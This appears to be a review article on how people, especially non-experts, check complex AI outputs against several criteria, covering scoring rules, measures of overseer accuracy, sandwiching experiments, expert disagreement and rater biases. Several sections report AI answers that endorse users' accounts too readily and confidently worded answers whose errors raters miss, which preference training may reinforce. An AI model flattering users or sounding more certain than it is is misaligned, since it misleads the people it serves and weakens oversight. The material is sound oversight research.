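# Human verification of complex AI outputs judged against several objectives at once

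## What does it mean to check an AI output against several objectives?

An AI system's answer to a practical request usually has to be good in several ways at once. A market report should be accurate and complete, and a program should work and be readable to other programmers. The overseer is the person who decides whether the output is acceptable. An overseer who lacks the knowledge to produce the output, or to check all of it alone, is a non-expert. Most people are non-experts on much of what they ask an AI system to do, and they often ask because they lack this knowledge.

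An objective becomes a criterion once someone has stated it clearly enough to judge an output against it. For example, "keep it cheap" is too vague, but "no more than 150 euros per person" is clear enough. Most criteria allow trade-offs, since a slightly more expensive plan may be worth the money if it is much better in other ways. But if an output fails a hard requirement, high scores on other criteria cannot make up for it.

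Checking outputs is one part of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when something needs correcting. They add that to intervene, an overseer needs the power to act and enough understanding to see that action is necessary. Non-experts often have the power to act without this understanding.

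### Where people make these checks

Developers collect such judgements while training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict what people prefer, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. The method assumes that people can often recognise a good answer even where nobody could write a formula for one, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026). The same paper cites a review of major studies using the method, most of which did not report how much their annotators agreed. Annotators can also give a yes or no to a single output, or write comments, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

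A preference between two outputs is a single overall judgement, without separate scores for each objective, so the reasons for it are not recorded. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more polite or just shorter. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) object that a model trained only on the preference may not learn what to do when truth and politeness conflict. Some teams therefore keep the objectives separate. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), annotators score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety, so a detailed answer should score fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with its own training data. A single preference can also be based on several criteria. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*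 (2025), three to five people judged each sample independently, and the guidelines for code added code comments and coding style to the usual standards.

The second place is in tests of AI systems, where the criteria usually take the form of a rubric, a written list that often assigns points or weights. Rubrics come from schools and universities. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each dimension of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which break every criterion down into a yes-or-no question. They also note that language models, called AI judges in this role, now do much of the scoring. These tests are useful for learning how scores can be combined, but they offer little evidence of how well people judge.

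The last place is review before use, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient before anyone acts on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrong or harmful outcomes.

### Two plans for the same visit

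Suppose an organiser asks an AI system to plan a two-day city visit for ten people. The organiser cares about cost, step-free access, correct opening hours and variety. The system offers two plans, and the organiser scores each out of 10.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 | 7 |
| Step-free access | 9 | 7 |
| Correct opening hours | 2 | 7 |
| Variety | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 7.25 | 7.0 |
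| Lowest score | 2 | 7 |

Plan A gets a 2 for opening hours because it includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, but it still has the higher average.

The average is a weighted sum with equal weights. To calculate a weighted sum, the organiser gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With four equal weights of 0.25, plan A wins by a quarter of a point. If opening hours get the weight *w* and the other three criteria share the rest equally, plan A's total is 9 − 7*w*, while plan B's is 7 whatever the weights. B overtakes A once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. A therefore wins if opening hours count for 25% of the total and B wins if they count for 30%, but few organisers could justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

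Raising the weight does not fix the problem, because a weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough points on one criterion can offset a loss on another. At a weight of 0.30, a plan with the same closed museum and 10s everywhere else would score 7.6 and beat B again. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing for this weakness by calculating how much of the total score an output can keep if it fails completely on something essential and satisfies everything else. With equal weights, the visit plan would keep 75%.

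The organiser could avoid weights if one plan scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. But A is ahead on three criteria and B on the fourth, so the scores alone don't determine which is better. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that a decision also needs a rule that fixes which objectives apply, which of them override preferences, and whose interests count.

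One such rule ranks plans by their lowest score. It puts B first because B's lowest score is 7 and A's is 2. The rule's obvious defect is that it treats all low scores alike. It would still have rejected A if the 2 had been for variety, even though a slightly monotonous weekend is a much smaller problem than arriving at a closed museum.

A hard requirement deals with the two cases differently. The organiser requires every venue to be open at the planned time, rejects any plan that fails, and only then compares the scores of the rest. This requires a cut-off, which a score out of 10 may not supply. For example, B's 7 for step-free access might mean that one stop has a flight of stairs. If so, and one of the ten visitors uses a wheelchair, B fails as well. The right verdict is then to send both plans back, but ranking can only show which plan is better, not that both are unacceptable.

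### Rules that published tests use

Travel planning is a popular test for AI systems, so the example has real counterparts. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes one, TravelPlanner, in which a plan passes only if it meets eight commonsense constraints and five hard ones. *ATLAS* (2025) explains that hard constraints come straight from the user's request, such as the budget, while commonsense constraints are unstated practical matters, such as a sensible route. Both kinds are hard requirements in the sense used here, because a plan that violates any of them fails. Under this all-or-nothing rule, a planner that met each of the thirteen constraints 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 51% of the time.

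Whether a travel plan passes depends heavily on where the test's designers set the cut-offs. *VeriTrip* (2026) allows a plan to exceed the budget by 10% but limits commuting to 35% of activity time on full days. *WorldTravel* (2026) treats feasible timing as a hard requirement and the traveller's preferences as soft ones. A plan can meet every hard requirement and still be poor. *Trip+* (2026) adds a simulated traveller with a profile, who goes through the plan minute by minute to estimate fatigue, time pressure and fit with preferences. In its tests, current AI agents often did badly on these softer criteria.

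Other tests mix the two approaches. The clearest published formula comes from Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a test of 100 programming tasks, and it has three parts:

- Weighted criteria give partial credit, as in an ordinary weighted sum between 0 and 1.
- Some criteria are "blockers". If one fails, the total cannot rise above a cap, for example 0.60.
- "Gates" carry no weight at all. If one fails, the total is 0.

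In the visit example, A starts at 0.725 and B at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If correct opening hours are a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, A drops to 0.60 and loses to B. If they are a gate, A drops to zero.

Making every criterion a gate can hide differences in quality. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that four of their seven models completed tasks perfectly in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so pass-or-fail marking would hardly have told them apart. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, gives a similar reason for limiting gates, which is that they count one mistake the same as twenty. It reserves them for failures that spoil the whole answer, such as recommending lilies, which are toxic to cats, to someone for whom that matters.

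Gates differ mostly in how strict they are. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives specified failures negative weights and checks fatal ones separately. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives no credit for the shape of a machined part if the cutting tool would collide with something. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the score as a training signal and reduces the reward to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two.

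These precautions address a pattern found in AI outputs. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation was wrong. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company and sets a 48-hour deadline. A weak answer gives the company's value but leaves out what the deadline reveals about the buyer. Answers that failed any mandatory criterion scored zero, and the best model avoided a zero on only 27.9% of tasks. The answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so an ordinary weighted sum would have given them respectable marks even though they had solved the wrong problem.

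### Three ways to divide the work

Someone has to produce the scores before a rule can combine them, and producing them is the laborious part. People can break that work into smaller pieces in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

Per-criterion scoring divides the check by criterion. The organiser reads the whole plan for cost, then again for access, and so on, and combines the scores afterwards. Claim decomposition divides the plan itself into short statements ("the museum opens on Mondays", "lunch costs 18 euros"), and the organiser checks whether each is true. Fragment attribution links every score or verdict to the passage it is based on, such as a score of 2 for opening hours to the line about Monday's museum visit. The organiser can use any of these methods alone or combine them.

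Checking an output one claim at a time suits facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who check the facts in AI outputs, in some cases with search results and evidence on the screen. But checking claims separately can miss properties of the whole output. An organiser could confirm every price in the plan and still miss that the total is over budget, and could not tell from any single statement whether the plan is varied or monotonous.

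Some of the pieces also remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI in AI safety research, points out that most methods for overseeing difficult work split it into subtasks, some of which still call for judgements on which experts disagree. It also warns that an overseer who combines the results will be too confident if they treat errors with a common source as independent. For example, six opening times from the same outdated website are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

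### Measuring the overseer

To test whether any of this helps, researchers compare the overseer's verdicts with a reference judgement, which the experiment treats as correct. This judgement may come from experts, a majority vote or a known answer. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference.

Accuracy can be very misleading. If 20 of 100 outputs are faulty, an overseer who approves all 100 without reading them has an accuracy of 80%. But the overseer's catch rate (the share of faulty outputs identified as faulty) is zero, and so is the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs called faulty).

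| Overseer | Faulty outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict reader | 15 | 16 | 79% | 75% | 20% |
| Lenient reader | 10 | 5 | 85% | 50% | 6% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The strict reader is less accurate than the person who reads nothing, but is the better overseer if faulty outputs do harm. Approving a faulty output is an example of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong.

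The strict and the lenient reader are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but they differ in how much evidence they want before they complain. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report them. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Both readers score about 1.5. The distinction matters for judging any aid to oversight, because a warning that makes people more suspicious will raise their catch rate, and usually their false alarm rate, without making them better at detecting errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports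 two online experiments that used the theory to measure how well people validate information extracted by an AI system.

When an output is judged on several criteria, a checker can be right to reject it but for the wrong reason. If an organiser rejects plan A because it looks expensive, when its actual fault is something else, the rejection still counts towards the catch rate. To tell whether the organiser found the actual fault, a study has to measure each criterion separately or ask the organiser to point to the faulty passage.

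The last two measures are time and confidence. Time matters because a check that takes as long as redoing the job is of little use, and confidence matters because people act on it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants attach one of five confidence levels to each answer, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. At each level, the researchers compared the stated confidence with the share of answers that were right, then averaged the gaps. A small average gap means that people are well calibrated, or right about as often as they expect to be.

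### Sandwiching

Every one of these measures except time needs a reference judgement. This makes research on non-experts difficult, because overseers most need help with outputs that nobody around them can judge, and then nobody can tell whether the help worked. Bowman and colleagues took up an earlier proposal for getting round this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did. If the method failed, the researchers revise it and start again. They hope to find a method that works at the first attempt and no longer needs the experts.

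The paper uses medical advice as its example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of bad information. The test is whether people without medical training can get only sound advice from the model. Clinicians would judge whether they had succeeded at the end.

The 2022 experiment was a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and known answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit instead of the 15 to 30 minutes it ordinarily takes to read. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded one person from each group because they scored so well unaided (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as non-experts.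 The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not get. People using the assistant did better than they or the model did alone, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a follow-up, found no overall advantage for the kinds of assistance it tested.

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a choice between visit plans has no single right answer. A local guide could supply reliable reference scores for opening hours and step-free access, but two guides might reasonably disagree about variety. Even if they agreed on every score, they would need a rule for combining them. An overseer who picks plan A is right if the scores are averaged but wrong if opening hours are a hard requirement. A researcher who wants to use sandwiching for outputs with several objectives therefore has to choose the rule and tell participants what it is before counting their mistakes.

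## How well do non-experts judge complex AI outputs, and what errors do they make?

In two recent papers, trained writers and ordinary readers judged the same pairs of fiction passages on the same two criteria, so the results show on which criterion the groups disagree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Almost all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the usual degree in creative writing in the United States. They also served as the expert judges, though nobody judged their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

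Each judge saw two excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The judges were asked which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also had a passage by the real author to compare.

The researchers prompted the models with the same instructions the writers got: 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. They also fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

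*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the contest with 131 lay judges and settles each pair by a majority vote of three experts or five lay judges. Both papers have 28 experts and matching figures for expert agreement, so they probably report the same expert judgements rather than a replication.

The table gives the share of verdicts in favour of the AI excerpt.

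| Condition and criterion | Experts, majority vote | Lay judges, majority vote | Experts, single verdicts | Lay judges, single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, writing quality | 17% | 56% | 27% | 57% |
| Prompting, fidelity to style | 28% | 47% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning, writing quality | 62% | 69% | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, fidelity to style | 81% | 80% | 74% | 80% |

For prompting, the single verdicts are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues published. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.36, which means they picked the AI excerpt 27% of the time. It does not mean they preferred the human excerpt by nearly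 eight to one. The same conversion reproduces the probabilities that the paper gives for the fine-tuned excerpts.

When the AI was prompted, experts and lay judges disagreed most about writing quality. Experts clearly preferred the human excerpts, while lay judges slightly preferred the AI ones. On fidelity to style, experts again preferred the human excerpts, but lay judges split almost evenly, even though they were shown the real author's prose. The two groups' judgments were much closer when the AI was fine-tuned. In the larger sample, though, lay judges still favoured the AI excerpts on writing quality by a wider margin than experts did.

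Lay readers have a real but small preference for prompted AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but the judges' majority votes favored prompted AI writing by 84 to 66, a margin that coin tosses would often produce. The evidence for a preference comes from the 516 readers, whose 57% in favor of AI writing is clearly above half. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models write, and the gap between the two groups of readers is the more useful result.

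### What the two groups looked for

Judges had to explain each choice in two to five sentences and point to passages, which gives some idea of how they made their choices. Lay judges mostly praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow". They also mentioned emotional effect, but usually didn't say what produced it. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79 for lay judges) and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what a character's behaviour revealed, and whether an image served the theme.

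One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The complaint is defensible as a judgment of quality, but if the judge counted the long sentences against the excerpt's fidelity to Wallace, that was a mistake, because they were evidence that it matched his style.

Clichés seem to explain a small part of the gap. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In comparisons involving prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more strongly Pangram marked it as AI-generated, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers did not penalise such excerpts, but their forced choices don't show whether they missed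 the clichés or did not mind them.

Lay judges also disagreed among themselves. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the matches that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On writing quality under prompting, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts would pick the same excerpt about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54% of the time. A group of lay readers can therefore have a stable average preference even though any one reader's verdict is close to unpredictable. This matters for oversight because often only one person reads an AI output.

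### A fault that lay raters missed in advice

People can disagree about fiction without anyone being wrong, but this is harder to say of emotional advice, where trained people look for specific behaviour in an answer. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 answer roughly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

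The researchers sorted the answers' behaviour into three kinds. Soothing treats the writer's feelings as understandable, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing mostly means agreeing with the writer's account of what happened and who is to blame. Endorsement worries the researchers because an answer that takes the writer's side without question may make a conflict worse. However, they measured only the answers, not what happened to anyone afterwards.

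Both personas soothed more than the plain model. The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona did the opposite. Yet lay raters found the versions about equally helpful and desirable, so overall ratings alone would have given a developer little reason to choose between them.

When the researchers compared judgements of endorsement itself, a majority vote of lay raters caught 60% of the cases that both clinically trained annotators had identified, with a false alarm rate of 14%. In signal detection theory, this gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.3, slightly below the 1.5 of the strict and lenient readers in the first section. The lay raters could distinguish endorsing answers from the others, but they were reluctant to call an answer endorsing. Without that reluctance, raters with the same sensitivity would have caught about 75% of the cases, but their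 false alarm rate would have risen to 25%.

The 60% figure overstates how well non-experts judge these outputs. It already reflects a majority vote, which removes individual slips but not errors that most raters share. It also covers only cases on which both trained annotators agreed, which are probably the clearer ones.

Warmth may be part of the reason. A supportive tone is easy to notice, and readers might expect a warm answer to be good in other respects. But judging endorsement from tone would have been close to guessing, because the correlation between soothing and endorsing across the answers was only 0.04.

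### Experts disagree too

All these catch rates assume the experts are right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give reason to be careful about that assumption in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems one step at a time and had people rate each decision on separate criteria, including clinical validity (whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence so far) and potential harm (from none to severe).

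In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error that needed correcting, 0.16 on whether it could do moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

Chen and colleagues describe the ten pilot participants as having "clinical backgrounds" and distinguish them from three senior physicians, who settled the hardest cases in the main study and are also among the paper's authors. The pilot shows how much people with clinical backgrounds agree with each other, but it does not show that three experienced cardiologists would disagree as much.

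A kappa near zero can also correspond to quite different rates of agreement, depending on how often raters say yes. The following table shows how often two annotators would agree at each of the three kappa values, for two assumed shares of yes answers.

| Question | Kappa | Same answer, if half the ratings are yes | Same answer, if 90% are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 | 64% | 87% |
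| Could it do moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 | 58% | 85% |
| Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 | 52% | 83% |

When annotators say yes to nearly everything, two of them will usually agree, but chance alone would make them agree almost as often. Kappa then stays low because their few "no" answers fall on different cases. Even with high raw agreement, annotators who cannot agree on which cases are exceptions are a poor reference for testing whether someone else can find those exceptions.

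The choice of cases probably also lowered agreement. An AI judge had already flagged each of the 50 decisions as the first serious failure in its case, so the sample lacked plainly sound decisions, on which clinicians would easily agree.

The main study supports this only in part. Three annotators from the same pool rated each of 1,372 decisions, including sound ones. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows the group of raters to change. Alpha was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 for clinical validity and 0.23 for harm. Annotators agreed most on the final diagnosis, which they could compare with a documented answer. They agreed poorly on clinical validity and harm, which required them to judge what a reasonable clinician would do or what might have happened next. Clinicians differ over which omissions matter,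 how long a test can wait and where moderate harm becomes severe.

Chen and colleagues used the median of the three annotators' ratings unless the ratings were far apart or an annotator disputed an important decision. In those cases, which made up 23% of decisions, a senior physician decided. Every decision therefore has a reference judgement, but a non-expert who disagrees with it on harm may well agree with one of the annotators.

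Reviewers of research reports have similar trouble. In *The Alien Space of Science*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated research directions, five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written reports. Two experts who judged the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time. Random choices would give 50% on average, and a four-to-one split on every pair would give 60%. The estimate is rough because there were only ten pairs, but such low agreement limits what a test of non-experts could show. A non-expert who agreed with a given expert 58% of the time would score little better than chance, even though another expert would do no better.

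Simple agreement percentages can overstate how much experts agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about published studies on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed on 310 of 336 items, or 92%, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers took this as a reason to prefer other measures, since a single differing answer among three has a large effect on alpha. But at least two of three people will always agree on a yes-or-no question, and three people guessing among four options would reach that level of agreement on about 63% of questions.

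Experts can agree closely when they score complex AI outputs. For *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 AI-written surveys of scientific literature on seven criteria, and their agreement scores averaged above 0.80 on every criterion. All three had written surveys before and used the same rubric. Either their experience or the rubric could explain the agreement, and no group scored the same surveys without the rubric to show how much it contributed. The agreement also doesn't prove that their scores were right, because three people with similar training can make the same mistake.

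Experts' standards can also shift after they have made a judgement. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers and told them which of the passages they had preferred were AI-generated. Several lost confidence in their judgement. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Lay judges had also rewarded readability, so the two groups may differ partly in what they pay attention to, and experts do not always pay attention to the other qualities they know to look for.

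### When one score leaks into another

Scoring several criteria separately is useful only if raters judge each one on its own, and psychologists have doubted for a century that they do. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied ratings that army officers gave their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. He concluded that the officers let their general opinion of a man influence every score, and he called this a halo.

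A simple model shows why the halo effect is awkward for anyone who combines scores. Suppose that an overseer's score for criterion *j* is

*s*ⱼ = *q*ⱼ + *h* + *e*ⱼ

where *q*ⱼ is the score the output deserves, *h* is the push from the overall impression and *e*ⱼ is a random slip. If the slips are independent, they tend to cancel out in the average as the number of criteria grows. But *h* is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it untouched. Adding criteria gives the overseer a steadier total with the same bias in it.

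This error also affects hard requirements. In the city visit example, plan A deserved a 2 for opening hours. An organiser who likes how well the plan reads and adds two points to every score gives it a 4. If the cut-off is 4, the plan passes with the visit to the closed museum still in it.

A halo effect is difficult to prove from correlated scores alone, because good qualities often go together. For example, a careful writer tends to get both facts and spelling right. Proving the effect requires a case in which one quality changes and another certainly does not.

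In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark whether AI outputs contained each of ten kinds of error. Some outputs answered a different request from the one shown, such as a summary of the wrong article. This mismatch makes an output irrelevant, but it cannot make its statements less true or make it contradict itself. Crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Scores for repetition and formatting stayed about the same.

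Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and then find faults to match. Part of the effect may instead come from annotators misunderstanding or not following the instructions. Someone might take "contradiction" to include contradicting the request, although the instructions defined it as an answer being inconsistent with itself. Some may also have failed to judge facts in absolute terms, even though they were told to. Either way, a factuality score that falls when an answer is off topic does not measure factuality alone. The researchers thought that more precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators might reduce the problem.

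In the same paper, a second group gave each output a single overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever they thought important. The researchers then calculated how far each error, as marked by the first group, lowered that score. Refusals to answer lowered it most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. One likely reason is that a refusal is obvious, whereas a false statement may take several minutes to check. Consistent with this, crowdworkers agreed more about refusals (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure) than about factual errors (0.64).

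### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues then varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own judgments as the reference.

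Crowdworkers generally undercounted factual errors, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates of errors hardly varied with complexity. Overall scores rose with both assertiveness (correlation 0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlation with assertiveness doesn't show whether people liked answers because they were assertive or thought them assertive because they were good.

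The models in this 2023 experiment made far more obvious mistakes than current ones do, and the researchers who supplied the reference knew what they hoped to find. The size of the effect may well be different now. Its direction matters because developers train models on human preferences. If people prefer a confident tone, training will tend to produce confident answers, including wrong ones, and non-experts are worst at finding errors in confident answers. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality.

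### Names and expectations

Raters can form an impression that affects their scores before they read any of the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the styles, such as a sonnet and a version in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In 2025, 556 people each judged which passage better matched the named style in five pairs.

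- Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time.
- With true labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time.
- With the labels swapped, so that the AI passage appeared under Queneau's name, they chose it 61.5% of the time.

The labels caused the gap of 13.7 percentage points between the true-label and swapped-label conditions, since the passages were the same and the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. But the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so readers may have been deferring to a famous author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with more neutral labels, but only with AI judges, so either explanation could still hold for human judges.

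*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) examined people's opinions of a whole AI system after they had used it, whereas participants in the previous experiment judged particular passages. Each of 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Beforehand, they saw a page introducing the model, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a better model from the same company for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

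Participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate an image, wrote a job application message that had to meet four requirements, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and intelligence. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric.

The quality of the work depended on which model participants used, not on how it was described, but the description did affect their opinions of the model. Before the tasks, participants who had read the inflated description rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. Because the best model cannot be oversold and the worst cannot be undersold, participants with inflated descriptions had weaker models on average. If ratings had followed the models'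 actual quality, theirs should have ended up lower than the others'.

The researchers also found that whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted a change of opinion, with standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales. So did a gain in the participant's confidence in working with the model. The quality of the participant's work did not predict a change of opinion (−0.01 and 0.11).

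These numbers probably exaggerate the contrast. People reported both their expectations and their opinions, and two answers from the same person in the same mood tend to agree. The quality scores came from an AI judge that agreed with human raters only about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and that noise weakens any correlation with the scores. Morabito and colleagues do show that a description can shift people's ratings and that three tasks do not fully undo the shift. They did not ask participants to score outputs criterion by criterion, so the experiment does not show whether a flattering description also makes people miss a specific fault.

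The description did seem to affect how people worked. In the task with the initials, participants who had read the inflated description submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's wording as those who had read the deflated one. This may be a sign of overreliance, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the two groups also had different models on average.

### From taste to matters with a correct answer

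Much of this evidence concerns taste, and the numbers do not apply to factual criteria. When 57% of general readers' choices go to an AI excerpt that most experts reject, that figure is not an error rate, because the readers may want something else from a story. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers for this reason. On a factual question, such as whether a museum opens on Mondays, disagreement would mean that at least some readers were wrong.

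The habits behind the verdicts are more likely to carry over. Lay readers of fiction favored prose that was easy to follow, and crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in confidently worded answers. Both groups seem to have relied on qualities they could see at once. This is a legitimate way to judge fiction, since ease of reading is part of what makes writing good, but people who use it in place of checking facts will miss false statements that are well written.

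Labels and expectations may plausibly matter less when there is something definite to check. Morabito and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their descriptions made little difference to whether people felt the model had met their expectations in the image task, which had a fixed target, and the most difference in the initials task, which had no correct answer. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the initials last, so the effect may have grown because the task was open-ended or because people had been working with the model for longer.

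The existence of a correct answer helps an overseer only if they can find it. The organiser of the city visit can look up a museum's opening hours in a minute, and can then ignore how confidently the plan stated them. A patient reading an AI system's advice on combining two medicines also faces a question of fact, but may have no way to check the answer and little to judge it by except how it sounds. For such a person, a factual criterion can be harder to judge than a matter of taste, because readers can tell whether a story bored them.

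Endorsement in emotional advice, where an answer takes the writer's side too readily, falls somewhere in between. Raters can't look this up, but clinically trained people can recognise it, and lay raters found more than half of the clear cases.

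## What usability problems do people meet when they check AI outputs?

People can also misjudge an AI output because checking it is awkward, even if they know the subject well. They have to work out what each criterion means, find the relevant part of the output, judge each criterion separately, turn those judgements into scores, decide how much to check and stay attentive. Most of the people in the studies below had relevant expertise, but they still had trouble. None of the studies measured the share of faults people caught, so they show where people struggle but not how many faults they miss as a result.

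### Understanding the criteria

In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues at the German research organisation Fraunhofer watched 20 people judge eight short AI-written answers to a question about why a research organisation runs listening tests, which check audio quality. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before they collected data. They assigned five people to each of four rating methods, recorded how long each person took and how often they used the comment boxes, and interviewed them afterwards. The criteria were honesty and comprehensibility, each divided into four narrower criteria. Those for honesty were correctness, relevance, completeness and sticking to the source text.

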